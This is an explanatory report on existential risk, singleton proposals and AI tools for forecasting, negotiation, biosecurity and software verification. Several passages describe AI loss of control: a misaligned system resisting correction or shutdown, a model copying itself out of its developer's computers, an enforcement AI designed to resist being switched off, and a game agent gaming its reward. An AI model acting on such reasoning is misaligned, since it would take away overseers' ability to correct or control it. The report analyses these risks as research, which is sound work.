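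This plan assumes that the equipment reaches enough people and that they use it. *Securing Civilization Against Catastrophic Pandemics* proposes that essential workers keep food, water, power and policing going while everyone else stays at home until there is enough equipment for all. It also considers a stealth pandemic, which spreads widely with few symptoms and causes severe harm years later. Routine sequencing would have to find the pathogen, and experts would have to persuade people who felt well that they were in danger. Masks and filters would not protect crops, so a plant disease would need a separate defence.

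An abstract of Shulman's essay suggests that AI could help deploy these defences before the worst biological weapons appear. A country could also protect its own population without anyone else's permission, which makes this the least demanding item on the list.

**Famine and collapse.** After a nuclear war, soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Shulman expects advanced technology to protect neutral countries from this nuclear winter. They would need a way to feed themselves through years of poor harvests, and the countries at war would have to leave them alone. Protecting these countries would make extinction less likely but would not prevent the war. The same preparations would help after a natural disaster, but Ord's estimate of natural risk is so low that they could reduce it only slightly.

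Shulman also expects industry to become more like software, which anyone with a copy can use. A town with the right machines and designs could then rebuild its economy without a worldwide supply chain. This assumes the machines survive and can make their own replacements, including computer chips. People might also use the machines to make weapons, unless someone controlled what they produced.

**Space settlement.** Space settlements would protect against the loss of one inhabited place only if each could survive without supplies from the others. They would also make it harder to maintain a single authority, or "singleton". Bostrom notes that a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth. People who want the protection of both space settlements and a single authority therefore need an authority whose power extends to the colonies, or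 colonies too far apart to threaten each other.

**Weapons.** Shulman suggests that AI police systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Every major power would have to accept the system and be confident that it did not secretly favour a rival. The system would have to be able to find hidden weapons, act against any government that kept them, and resist later attempts to switch it off. Countries could keep their own parliaments and laws, but they would all answer to one authority on weapons. This is close to Bostrom's idea of a machine that enforces a few background rules.

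One country might try to impose this arrangement by building superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect other states to sabotage its projects. A weapon able to disarm every nuclear power would give rivals an especially strong reason for sabotage, since they could not be sure its owner would use it only to keep the peace. Negotiating the arrangement would reduce that danger, but it would require the broad agreement that a local strategy is supposed to make unnecessary.

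**Misaligned AI.** Defence against misaligned AI addresses AI's own danger, but the other defences depend on it, since a hostile superintelligence could disable them. Yudkowsky compared building one AI after another to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs eventually turns up. If a single uncontrolled system can cause a global catastrophe, having mostly friendly systems helps only if they can stop it. He thought that whether they could was a fact about technology that no policy could change. Policy could still affect how strong the friendly systems were and how much warning they had.

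*Friendly artificial intelligence*, an archived encyclopedia entry, describes AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", which would be only mildly superhuman but have wide powers of surveillance. It would guard against dangers such as nanotechnology and delay the development of other AI until people had solved the safety problems. Because it could step in early, it would not have to defeat a mature superintelligence. But a project it failed to detect might become too powerful for it to stop.

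**Unknown dangers.** Faster research is the only item on the list that does not depend on knowing the threat in advance. Bostrom argued in 2003 that once someone has built one artificial mind, each additional copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware. A laboratory with enough computers could put a million copies to work on a new problem as soon as it appeared.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. The century from 1925 to 2025 produced penicillin and radar, but also biological weapons and the atomic bomb. Compressing it would have exposed people to existing dangers for less time before new defences arrived, but left them a tenth of the time to prepare for each new weapon. Faster research therefore reduces risk only if defences come early enough and governments can adopt them as quickly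 as researchers invent them.

War and misaligned AI, the two dangers that seem to need something like a single controller, are also the ones for which a defence has to bind people who do not want it. A country can filter its own air without its neighbour's help, but it cannot disarm its neighbour without the neighbour's cooperation. A more capable AI might design a better treaty or inspection method, but the neighbour could still refuse it.

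### Is advanced AI a single trial?

The fifth premise requires the defences to last, and newer AI is the most obvious threat to them. One answer, which Matthew Rendall gives in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, is that AI is a transition risk, which humanity faces only once. A week earlier, writing about Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) suspected that humanity would not survive in the long run without "a real game-changer".

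Rendall separates the question of whether superintelligence is possible from the question of whether humanity would survive its arrival. The first has a fixed answer, which nobody knows yet and which waiting will not change. Rendall borrows this point from Talbot Page, who wrote that a catastrophic hypothesis of this kind has only one "trial".

Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is possible and, if it is, a 20% chance that its arrival would be fatal. The total risk is 10%, however many centuries pass. If people mistakenly treated it as a separate 10% risk in each century, they would put the chance of catastrophe over ten centuries at 65%.

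Surviving the first superintelligence does not stop people, or the AI itself, from building a second. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom expects superintelligence to lead to more advanced superintelligence. The EA Forum entry on the time of perils links to a 2023 post by Jan Kulveit, who says in the title that there will be "multiple AI transitions". *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid catastrophe, treats stopping misaligned AI at roughly the human level as one challenge and keeping AI aligned beyond that level as another. If every new generation carries its own risk, AI risk recurs, at intervals that could be much shorter than a century.

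An aligned AI may have reason to keep the systems it designs aligned too. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) compares such an AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. An AI with good aims would likewise avoid changes that it expected to corrupt those aims. Steve Omohundro has proposed building on this by having each provably safe generation of AI help create the next.

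The total risk depends on whether later generations of AI are safer. If each has an independent 1% chance of going catastrophically wrong, the risk over a hundred generations is about 63%. If the first has a 1% chance and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2%. Gandhi's refusal shows why an AI would not deliberately adopt worse aims, but it could still make a mistake. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that it might have to make a million changes to its code without a catastrophic error.

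The reply also covers only the systems that aligned AI builds. A careless company or a hostile government could build another system without its help. Rendall accepts that some risk might persist after the transition unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all competitors. The single-trial argument works well for the question of whether superintelligence is possible, but it works for the danger from AI as a whole only if the first success prevents dangerous later attempts. That again requires a controller, or defences strong enough to make one unnecessary.

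### Suppressing every danger permanently

Thorstad's model requires total risk to become very low and stay there, and none of these defences can be expected to achieve that alone. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall accepts this requirement but argues that a benign singleton might meet it. It could respond to dangers that nobody had foreseen, and it would have no rivals to undo its work.

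Supporters turn to a singleton, even though several of the other defences are more plausible, because those defences could leave too much risk in place. Suppose the period risk is 20%, with 8 percentage points from disease, famine and industrial collapse, and 12 from war, AI and everything else. Permanently removing the first group would raise the value of the future from 4v to about 7.3v, while reducing the total to 0.1% would raise it to 999v. Defences that any country could adopt by itself would save many lives, but they would not end the time of perils while the other 12 points remained.

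Rendall thinks the odds may be against a benign singleton. He gives a probability of 5% or 10% that something, whether a benign singleton, space settlement or an unforeseen development, will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure should not be 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called it a subjective judgement but said 0.5% seemed clearly too low. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he thought it could be good, bad or neutral, and that a bad one would have the whole civilisation at its mercy.

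Even a good singleton might not survive some dangers. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a blog post on Technically Exists, defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it. For example, if physics allows an event that destroys everything in its path at the speed of light, no government or machine could see it coming. Such threats would set a minimum level of existential risk under any ruler. That minimum would matter little to Thorstad's calculation if it were one in a million per century, but a great deal if it were 1%.

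Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent threats to its own existence and supremacy, but these are not the same as threats to humanity. A machine that could survive a pandemic unharmed would not need to stop one to protect itself. It would protect people only for as long as its aims included their survival.

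## Can AI tools short of superintelligence improve risk management?

A protective superintelligence would have to be aligned, extremely capable and widely obeyed. Weaker AI systems might help people manage danger while leaving them in charge. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but argue that certain uses of AI could help humanity manage this and other existential risks. They suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now, and think more than half could sensibly do so once the tools matter more.

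Their argument does not depend on a singleton or a method for aligning superintelligence, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Better tools might help humanity get through a dangerous century, but a good forecasting program would not keep existential risk near zero for the next million years. In Thorstad's model, the tools would mostly lower present risk, and the value of doing that depends on whether something else later brings lasting safety.

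### What the tools would do

Epistemic tools help people anticipate dangers and think clearly about them. AI forecasters could estimate when a new technology will arrive and what it will change. Other tools could check facts, rate how truthful AI systems are, or help people work through moral questions before they make an irreversible mistake.

Coordination tools help groups reach and keep agreements that benefit all of them. Negotiating software might find an alternative that rival laboratories and governments all prefer to an AI race, and monitoring systems might show each side that the others are complying.

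Risk-targeted tools each deal with one threat, for example by protecting computer networks, looking for signs of a new epidemic, or doing AI safety research. Forethought emphasizes safety research because automating it could turn a task that looks impossible in the time available into one that mainly needs enough computing power.

Forecasting and coordination tools apply to the widest range of risks, since a system that gives early warning of a war might also give early warning of a famine.

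### Why a few months could matter

Companies will probably build most useful AI tools soon after they become possible. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important tool forward by decades. For commercially attractive tools, they think extra effort might gain only weeks or a few months. For tools that few customers want, or that few people have thought of, it might gain many months or even years.

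Some argue that even a small gain could matter a lot while AI is improving quickly, because a protective capability could then arrive before the dangerous one it is meant to counter. How much this helps depends on when the danger arises.

Suppose a dangerous capability becomes available in month 24 and the matching defence in month 26, and each month without the defence carries a 1% chance of disaster. Bringing the defence forward by three months removes about 2 percentage points of risk. If the defence had been due in month 48, the same three-month speedup would have cut the risk from about 21% to 19%, a similar gain. So when the monthly risk is constant, having the defence ready before the threat brings no extra benefit beyond reducing the time without protection.

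Now suppose the whole risk, a 10% chance of disaster, falls in the first days after the capability appears, because someone is waiting to use it. Moving the defence from month 26 to month 23 removes all of that risk, while moving it from month 48 to month 45 removes none. A small speed-up is therefore most valuable against a transition risk, and only if the two capabilities would have arrived close together. The defence also has to be in place by then, because a vaccine design or software fix protects no one until it is distributed.

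Forethought lists four ways to bring a tool forward:

- **Data.** Developers can collect examples of good work for models to learn from, such as a record of identified errors in past decisions. They can also write tests that score how well a system does the job, which gives other developers a target.
- **Scaffolding.** This is software built around a model that divides up a task, supplies information and checks the results. The next model may make it obsolete, but it could still be useful during a critical period.
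- **Computing power.** As AI does more research, progress in each field will depend on how much computing power people assign to it. Company leaders and governments could reserve some for protective work.
- **Barriers to adoption.** A tool may need a better interface, stronger privacy protection or a trusted brand before the institutions that need it will use it.

All four are forms of differential development. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) also relate the proposal to defensive acceleration, or def/acc, a wider programme of speeding up technologies that protect society. Their proposal covers only AI and concentrates on existential risk. Differential development can also mean slowing down dangerous technologies, but they leave this aside for two reasons. The first is that people who want a technology will resist a delay, while most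 people will support a useful new tool. The second is that if one company gives up a profitable line of research, another can take it up, whereas one team can build a tool without anyone's permission.

The second reason also implies a weakness in the strategy, since a careless team could make a dangerous breakthrough on its own. Speeding up defences without slowing anything else means trying to outpace developers who may have far more money.

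Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also consider influencing the basic design of AI instead of its uses. For example, developers might favour agents assembled from language models, whose intermediate steps people can read, over agents trained as a single opaque system. Influencing design could have longer-lasting effects, because later systems build on earlier designs. But it could require far more resources, since the leading companies largely decide which designs succeed, and it could do more to speed up AI progress in general.

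Some people object to the tools for the same reason, fearing that work on any AI application will bring more powerful AI before anyone is ready for it. The answer in the appendices depends on the tool. Negotiating software is peripheral to AI research, so it could speed up progress only by adding to general excitement and investment, and it might slow progress slightly by drawing talented people away from other work. This answer is convincing for tools like negotiating software.

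It is weaker for automated safety research, which could teach developers how to automate the rest of AI research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that this may do some harm, and say that people should weigh it against the benefit of having the tool sooner. Suppose the tool would lower the risk from AI's arrival from 10% to 8%, but would also hasten that arrival, leaving less time to prepare. The work would still be worthwhile if the lost time added 1 percentage point of risk, but not if it added 3. They estimate neither the benefit nor the harm, so the objection remains unresolved for a tool they consider among the most important.

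### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting is the clearest test of an epistemic tool because events eventually show who was right. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

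| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but in neither of the last two. If the teams had been equally good in summer 2026, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed about 94% of the time. The summer 2026 results therefore show little sign of the wide gap of a year earlier, though they do not prove that the teams were equally good.

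Individual professionals did better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Anyone who relies on AI forecasts therefore needs to know which systems to trust.

A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters'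 median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, the first time the institute had seen this.

The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, and the institute used a statistical method to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a two-year-old record of people working largely alone, although teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus results largely avoid this problem because the professionals and the AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment cited those tournaments as evidence for its view because people had been winning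 them by a large margin, but that margin had almost disappeared by summer 2026.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. When the institute showed GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, the current market prices, the model's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median did not reliably beat the price either, so this counts against the human forecasts too.

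Copying market prices is a serious limitation for risk management because the most important questions, such as whether a new technology will make a certain weapon easy to build, often have no active market. Forecasts on these questions are also hard to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of a century without the catastrophe is 37% if the first is right and 90% if the second is, so even a hundred years of evidence would only mildly favour the second. Success on questions that resolve within months gives some reason to trust a system's judgement about rarer dangers, but cannot show that its estimates of them are accurate.

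Accurate forecasts reduce risk only if people act on them. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than making them. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. A single probability gives officials little to act on. They also need to know why an event is likely and how each available policy would change its probability. Assembling human experts to answer these questions is usually too slow and expensive, but an AI system that can do a week's research in half an hour could answer them one after another. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes tools of this kind, including one for exploring the likely consequences of different plans.

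AI forecasts have started to appear outside tournaments. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists three AI systems' probabilities for political questions alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and includes the systems' reasons. This is closer to practical use than a leaderboard, because readers can examine the reasoning before an event happens. But it does not show that anyone made a better decision as a result. The forecasting results show that AI forecasting has improved very quickly, but not whether institutions manage risk better with it.

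Traders have adopted the technology faster. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a meeting with a company founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Stories like this support the objection that markets will build the tools anyway. If investors are already paying for better forecasters, a charity that builds another may only replace work a company would have done.

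Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that market investment could far exceed theirs, and that automation might later let anyone easily reproduce today's work. They reply that markets may take a year or two to respond, and that people can choose to work on tools with little commercial demand. This reply is weak for a general forecasting system, which investors already want. It is stronger for a dataset on how new weapons emerge, or for helping a health ministry use forecasts, because most of the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe go to people who would never pay for the tool.

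### Negotiation and trust

Coordination tools are meant to help when parties would all accept an agreement but cannot find it or do not trust each other to keep it. Forethought proposes that AI systems could process private information during negotiations without revealing it to the other side.

Suppose two AI companies are discussing a pause in training. One would accept up to eight weeks if its rival did the same, and the other would accept up to five. Both hide their limits, since revealing them could weaken their position or alarm investors. In an ordinary negotiation, they might offer two weeks and one week, and settle on one week. If each gave its true limit to a system that both trusted, the system could propose five weeks without telling either company the other's limit.

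They would still have to check that the pause was happening. Forethought suggests that AI could serve as an arms inspector that examines a sensitive site and reports only whether the owner has broken the agreement. The parties could erase the AI's memory after the inspection, so it would not retain trade secrets or military plans as a human inspector might. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* develops this idea of secure AI systems as intermediaries for information people would not otherwise share.

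Both uses require an unusual amount of trust in software. Each company would want to confirm that its rival had not tampered with the system and that the developer had not designed it to favour anyone. A government that suspected a hidden flaw in an inspection program would have little reason to allow the program into a weapons laboratory. Companies might also lie to the system. The company with the limit of five weeks might enter two to try to get a shorter pause, and the software could prevent this only if its rules made honesty the best strategy.

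As with disarmament, either side could still refuse, so the tools would help only rivals who could find a deal acceptable to both. Such deals may be common in AI development if many developers would slow down provided everyone else did.

Better coordination can also be harmful, since a cartel needs agreements and monitoring just as much as a disarmament treaty does. Forethought warns that tools for making binding commitments could encourage a race to extort others through credible threats, or lead people to lock in important choices before they understand them well enough. These tools could also help a small group take and keep power.

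*AI Tools for Existential Security* proposes these systems but does not report trials of them. A useful trial would have to separate several questions. A mediator is capable if test subjects reach better agreements with its help, and robust if they still do so when they have strong reasons to lie. It would improve risk management only if companies or governments used it to make an agreement about a real danger, and then kept that agreement when breaking it became profitable.

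### Screening and disease surveillance

For biological threats, Forethought proposes AI systems that would stop malicious buyers from obtaining the DNA of dangerous viruses, and others that would detect an outbreak early enough to contain it. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, but this works poorly for dangerous sequences that don't resemble known ones. An AI system that could judge what an unfamiliar sequence does would help catch those.

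The number of false alarms also matters, because harmless orders vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If ten of a million orders a year were dangerous, a program that caught nine of them but wrongly flagged one harmless order in a thousand would give experts about 1,000 false alarms to examine. Cutting the error rate to one in ten thousand would leave about 100. Companies might accept the cost of the second program but not the first, so greater accuracy could lead more companies to screen orders. But a determined buyer would look for a company that didn't screen, so full protection would need a rule that covered every supplier, which AI cannot provide by itself.

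Disease surveillance is valuable because it gives health authorities more time to respond. If infections double every five days, an outbreak detected ten days sooner will have a quarter as many cases. AI could search hospital records, laboratory results and genetic samples for patterns that people would miss. Forethought also imagines contact-tracing apps that advise each person based on detailed information about their own exposure, which would take far too much labour without automation. The extra time would help only if the authorities acted on the warning.

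An AI model that can predict what genetic sequences do might help defenders recognise a biological threat, but it might also help attackers create one. Attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model cannot supply directly, but better advice could mean fewer failed attempts. Defenders face physical delays too, because a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, whereas a software fix can reach millions of computers in a day. If AI improved both sides' knowledge equally, attackers might therefore benefit first.

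Controlling access to AI models could change that. An AI laboratory could give screening companies and health agencies a model with strong biological abilities while withholding the most dangerous knowledge from the public. Defenders would then have a lead until someone released or stole a comparable model. General defences such as filters and sterilising lamps would remain useful after that.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give another reason for starting early in fields like this one. AI will probably be slower to automate tasks such as experiments limited by the speed of biological processes, so later automation is less likely to make present work redundant. As with negotiation, *AI Tools for Existential Security* describes what screening and surveillance systems could do but does not measure their effects. To test screening, researchers would need to place test orders with many suppliers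 and count how many dangerous orders got through. For surveillance, they would need to measure how many days of warning a system gained and whether anyone used that time.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

Secure software could reduce existential risk by making it harder for people to steal powerful AI models and for a misaligned model to copy itself out of its developer's computers. It would also protect hospitals, power grids and other systems that people depend on in an emergency.

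AI is already good at finding flaws. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues), an AI agent worked out rules that a piece of software should obey, then searched for inputs that broke them. It found errors in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which scientists use throughout the world. Developers have fixed several of these errors, which is a small but real improvement for everyone who installs the software.

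Attackers can search for flaws too. When Anthropic used Claude to look for flaws in the Firefox browser, the model also wrote a few crude attacks, but they worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. Tom's Hardware reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, turned 72.4% of the flaws it identified in one component of Firefox into working attacks, a task at which earlier versions of Claude had usually failed.

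Similar fears arose over fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Anthropic points out that fuzzing did help attackers find flaws faster, but is now an essential part of defence. The company expects language models, too, to help defenders more in the end, but acknowledges that attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

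Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos to selected organisations before a general release. This is differential development through control of access. flyingpenguin (2026), a briefing on the project, questions whether the lead was significant. In one test, all eight freely downloadable models reproduced a detection credited to Mythos, and one of them cost $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Reproducing a known result can be easier than finding it first, so the test does not show that these models were as capable as Mythos. But it does suggest that restricting access to one model will not protect defenders for long.

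Defenders also face a harder task than attackers. If a program has 200 serious flaws and its developers fix 190, an attacker needs to find only one of the remaining ten. Many users will be slow to install the fixes, and each published fix can show attackers where to look. Finding flaws faster helps both sides, so it may not change the balance much.

In formal verification, a developer writes a precise statement of what a program must never do, then proves mathematically that the program never does it. Attackers cannot find a flaw that the proof has ruled out, however good their search tools are. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that sells formal verification, argues that security could come to depend on such proofs instead of a race to repair the next flaw. The difficulty has been the amount of labor required. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel,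 took about 20 person-years.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to remove much of that cost. Language models sometimes produce convincing nonsense, but nobody needs to trust them, because a small, reliable program called a proof checker rejects any proof with a mistake in it, and the model can then try again. Earlier, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to direct it.

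Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many other programs use. Anthropic and a company called Theorem started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which try many inputs but can miss the one that causes a crash. They turned what each test checked for into a mathematical statement about every input under 64 megabytes. Claude then proved each statement, and a proof checker called Rocq verified the proofs.

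EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library. Each proof shows that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

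The guarantees apply only to a simplified model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, on which each program runs as a single sequence of instructions with a fixed amount of memory. Most laptops, phones and servers use other kinds of processor, and many programs do several things at once. The proofs do not cover parts of a library that the tests never reach. They also address only crashes and memory errors, so a library could satisfy every statement and still give the wrong answer.

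In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty is deciding what to prove and how to represent the program's surroundings. They work for a verification company, but the point follows from the method, since a proof checker confirms that a statement is true, not that it was the right statement to prove. A proof that one entry point is secure doesn't protect a system if the developer overlooked another. Nor would a proof about memory errors stop an AI agent from misusing access that its owner had given it.

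Some of this work has already improved risk management. Once a developer repairs a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against people who install the repair. The proofs mainly show a new capability, because their protection depends on developers using the verified code and rechecking it after they change it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will make proofs cheaper, but that large projects and organisational inertia will remain obstacles for some time.

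Companies have good reasons to pay for this work. Keles (2026) says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verification start-ups have multiplied and that AI has brought the practice into the mainstream. Free software libraries are a partial exception, because thousands of companies may rely on one while none wants to pay for its security on behalf of the rest. Someone who wanted to speed up defence beyond what the market provides could pay to verify those libraries, persuade their maintainers to adopt the results, and keep the proofs up to date.

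## Is AI itself the largest danger to be managed?

The case for using AI to protect humanity assumes that AI will remove more danger than it creates. In several of the best-known estimates of existential risk, AI is the largest single source. If these estimates are right, developing advanced AI to defend against pandemics and war means taking the largest risk to avoid smaller ones.

The problem is worse because the danger would come before the protection. An AI able to protect people from every threat could also overpower them as soon as it existed, and it could protect them only if they survived. On this view, safety research is worth welcoming if people are going to build such an AI anyway, but it gives them no reason to build one.

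### How AI could cause a catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the possible causes of AI catastrophe into malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organisations, and AI that escapes control.

Malicious use needs only a few people. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world, attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent and killed 13 people. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could give such a group the expertise to do far more harm. A government could also use AI for surveillance and censorship to lock in its own rule.

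Competition over AI could lead to a disaster that nobody wanted. A company that spends six months on safety tests may lose its market to one that spends six weeks, and an army that keeps a person in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Companies and armies therefore have a reason to take risks that they would refuse if they had no rivals. Haste also makes accidents more likely, such as an AI company leaking a dangerous model or letting thieves steal it.

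Loss of control can start from a small mistake in a system's goal. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a harmless case in which developers rewarded an AI agent for scoring points in a racing game, and it learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. A superintelligent system with a slightly wrong goal could do much more damage. It would also have a reason to resist correction, because it could not reach its goal if people switched it off.

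Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises. AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then look for ways in which humanity might survive, and find four:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying people.
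- People reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying them.

Humanity needs only one of these four stories to work. If each has an even chance of working after the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. To bring that below 1%, the chance of each failing would have to drop from 50% to less than about 32%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out a significant risk of destruction without being unreasonably confident in these stories. They define destruction broadly, to include near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and they look ahead a few thousand years.

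This approach makes sceptics specify the ways they expect humanity to survive, but it cannot establish how likely each one is. Someone who is 99% sure that the science will stall can put the risk below 1% without further argument. The ways of surviving may also fail together. For example, a race between countries makes a ban harder to agree on and leaves developers less time to check their systems' goals.

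### How large do people think the risk is?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten. He put nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each, and engineered pandemics at one in 30 (also recorded in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). Ord warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high and the pandemic figure three times too low, engineered pandemics would be the larger risk, at one in ten compared with one in 30 for AI.

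Ord's numbers are one person's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group for forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

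AI researchers have given higher estimates in response to a broader question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The question had no time limit.

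*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of the audience at a Harvard University event, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend an event about AI risk are more likely to be worried about it already. Surveys of safety researchers have the same problem, since people who think the danger is negligible rarely choose to work on it.

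Ignorance could distort the answers in the other direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. (P(doom) is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Experts fall into two camps, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people can't control. The survey can't establish whether reading more about safety would correct a mistake or only acquaint people with one side's arguments.

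Two sets of forecasts from 2026 compare AI with other dangers. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, Metaculus users gave extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a 5% chance, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. It asked them about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and about two possible worlds, one where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030 and one where it is still only a capable assistant.

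| Who made the estimate | Outcome | From any cause | From AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 16.7% | 10% | 60% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% | 3% | 60% |
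| AI experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people dead within five years, by 2100 | 15% | 10% | 67% |

The shares are rough, because most of them come from dividing one typical answer by another, but they vary much less than the totals. Superforecasters in 2022 thought extinction from AI was far less likely than Ord did, but like him, they thought it was much more likely than extinction from nuclear war.

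AI is not the largest risk on every measure. The same superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, and AI a 2.13% chance. A nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave none. The 2026 experts attributed only about 30% of catastrophic risk to AI in a scenario where progress is slow.

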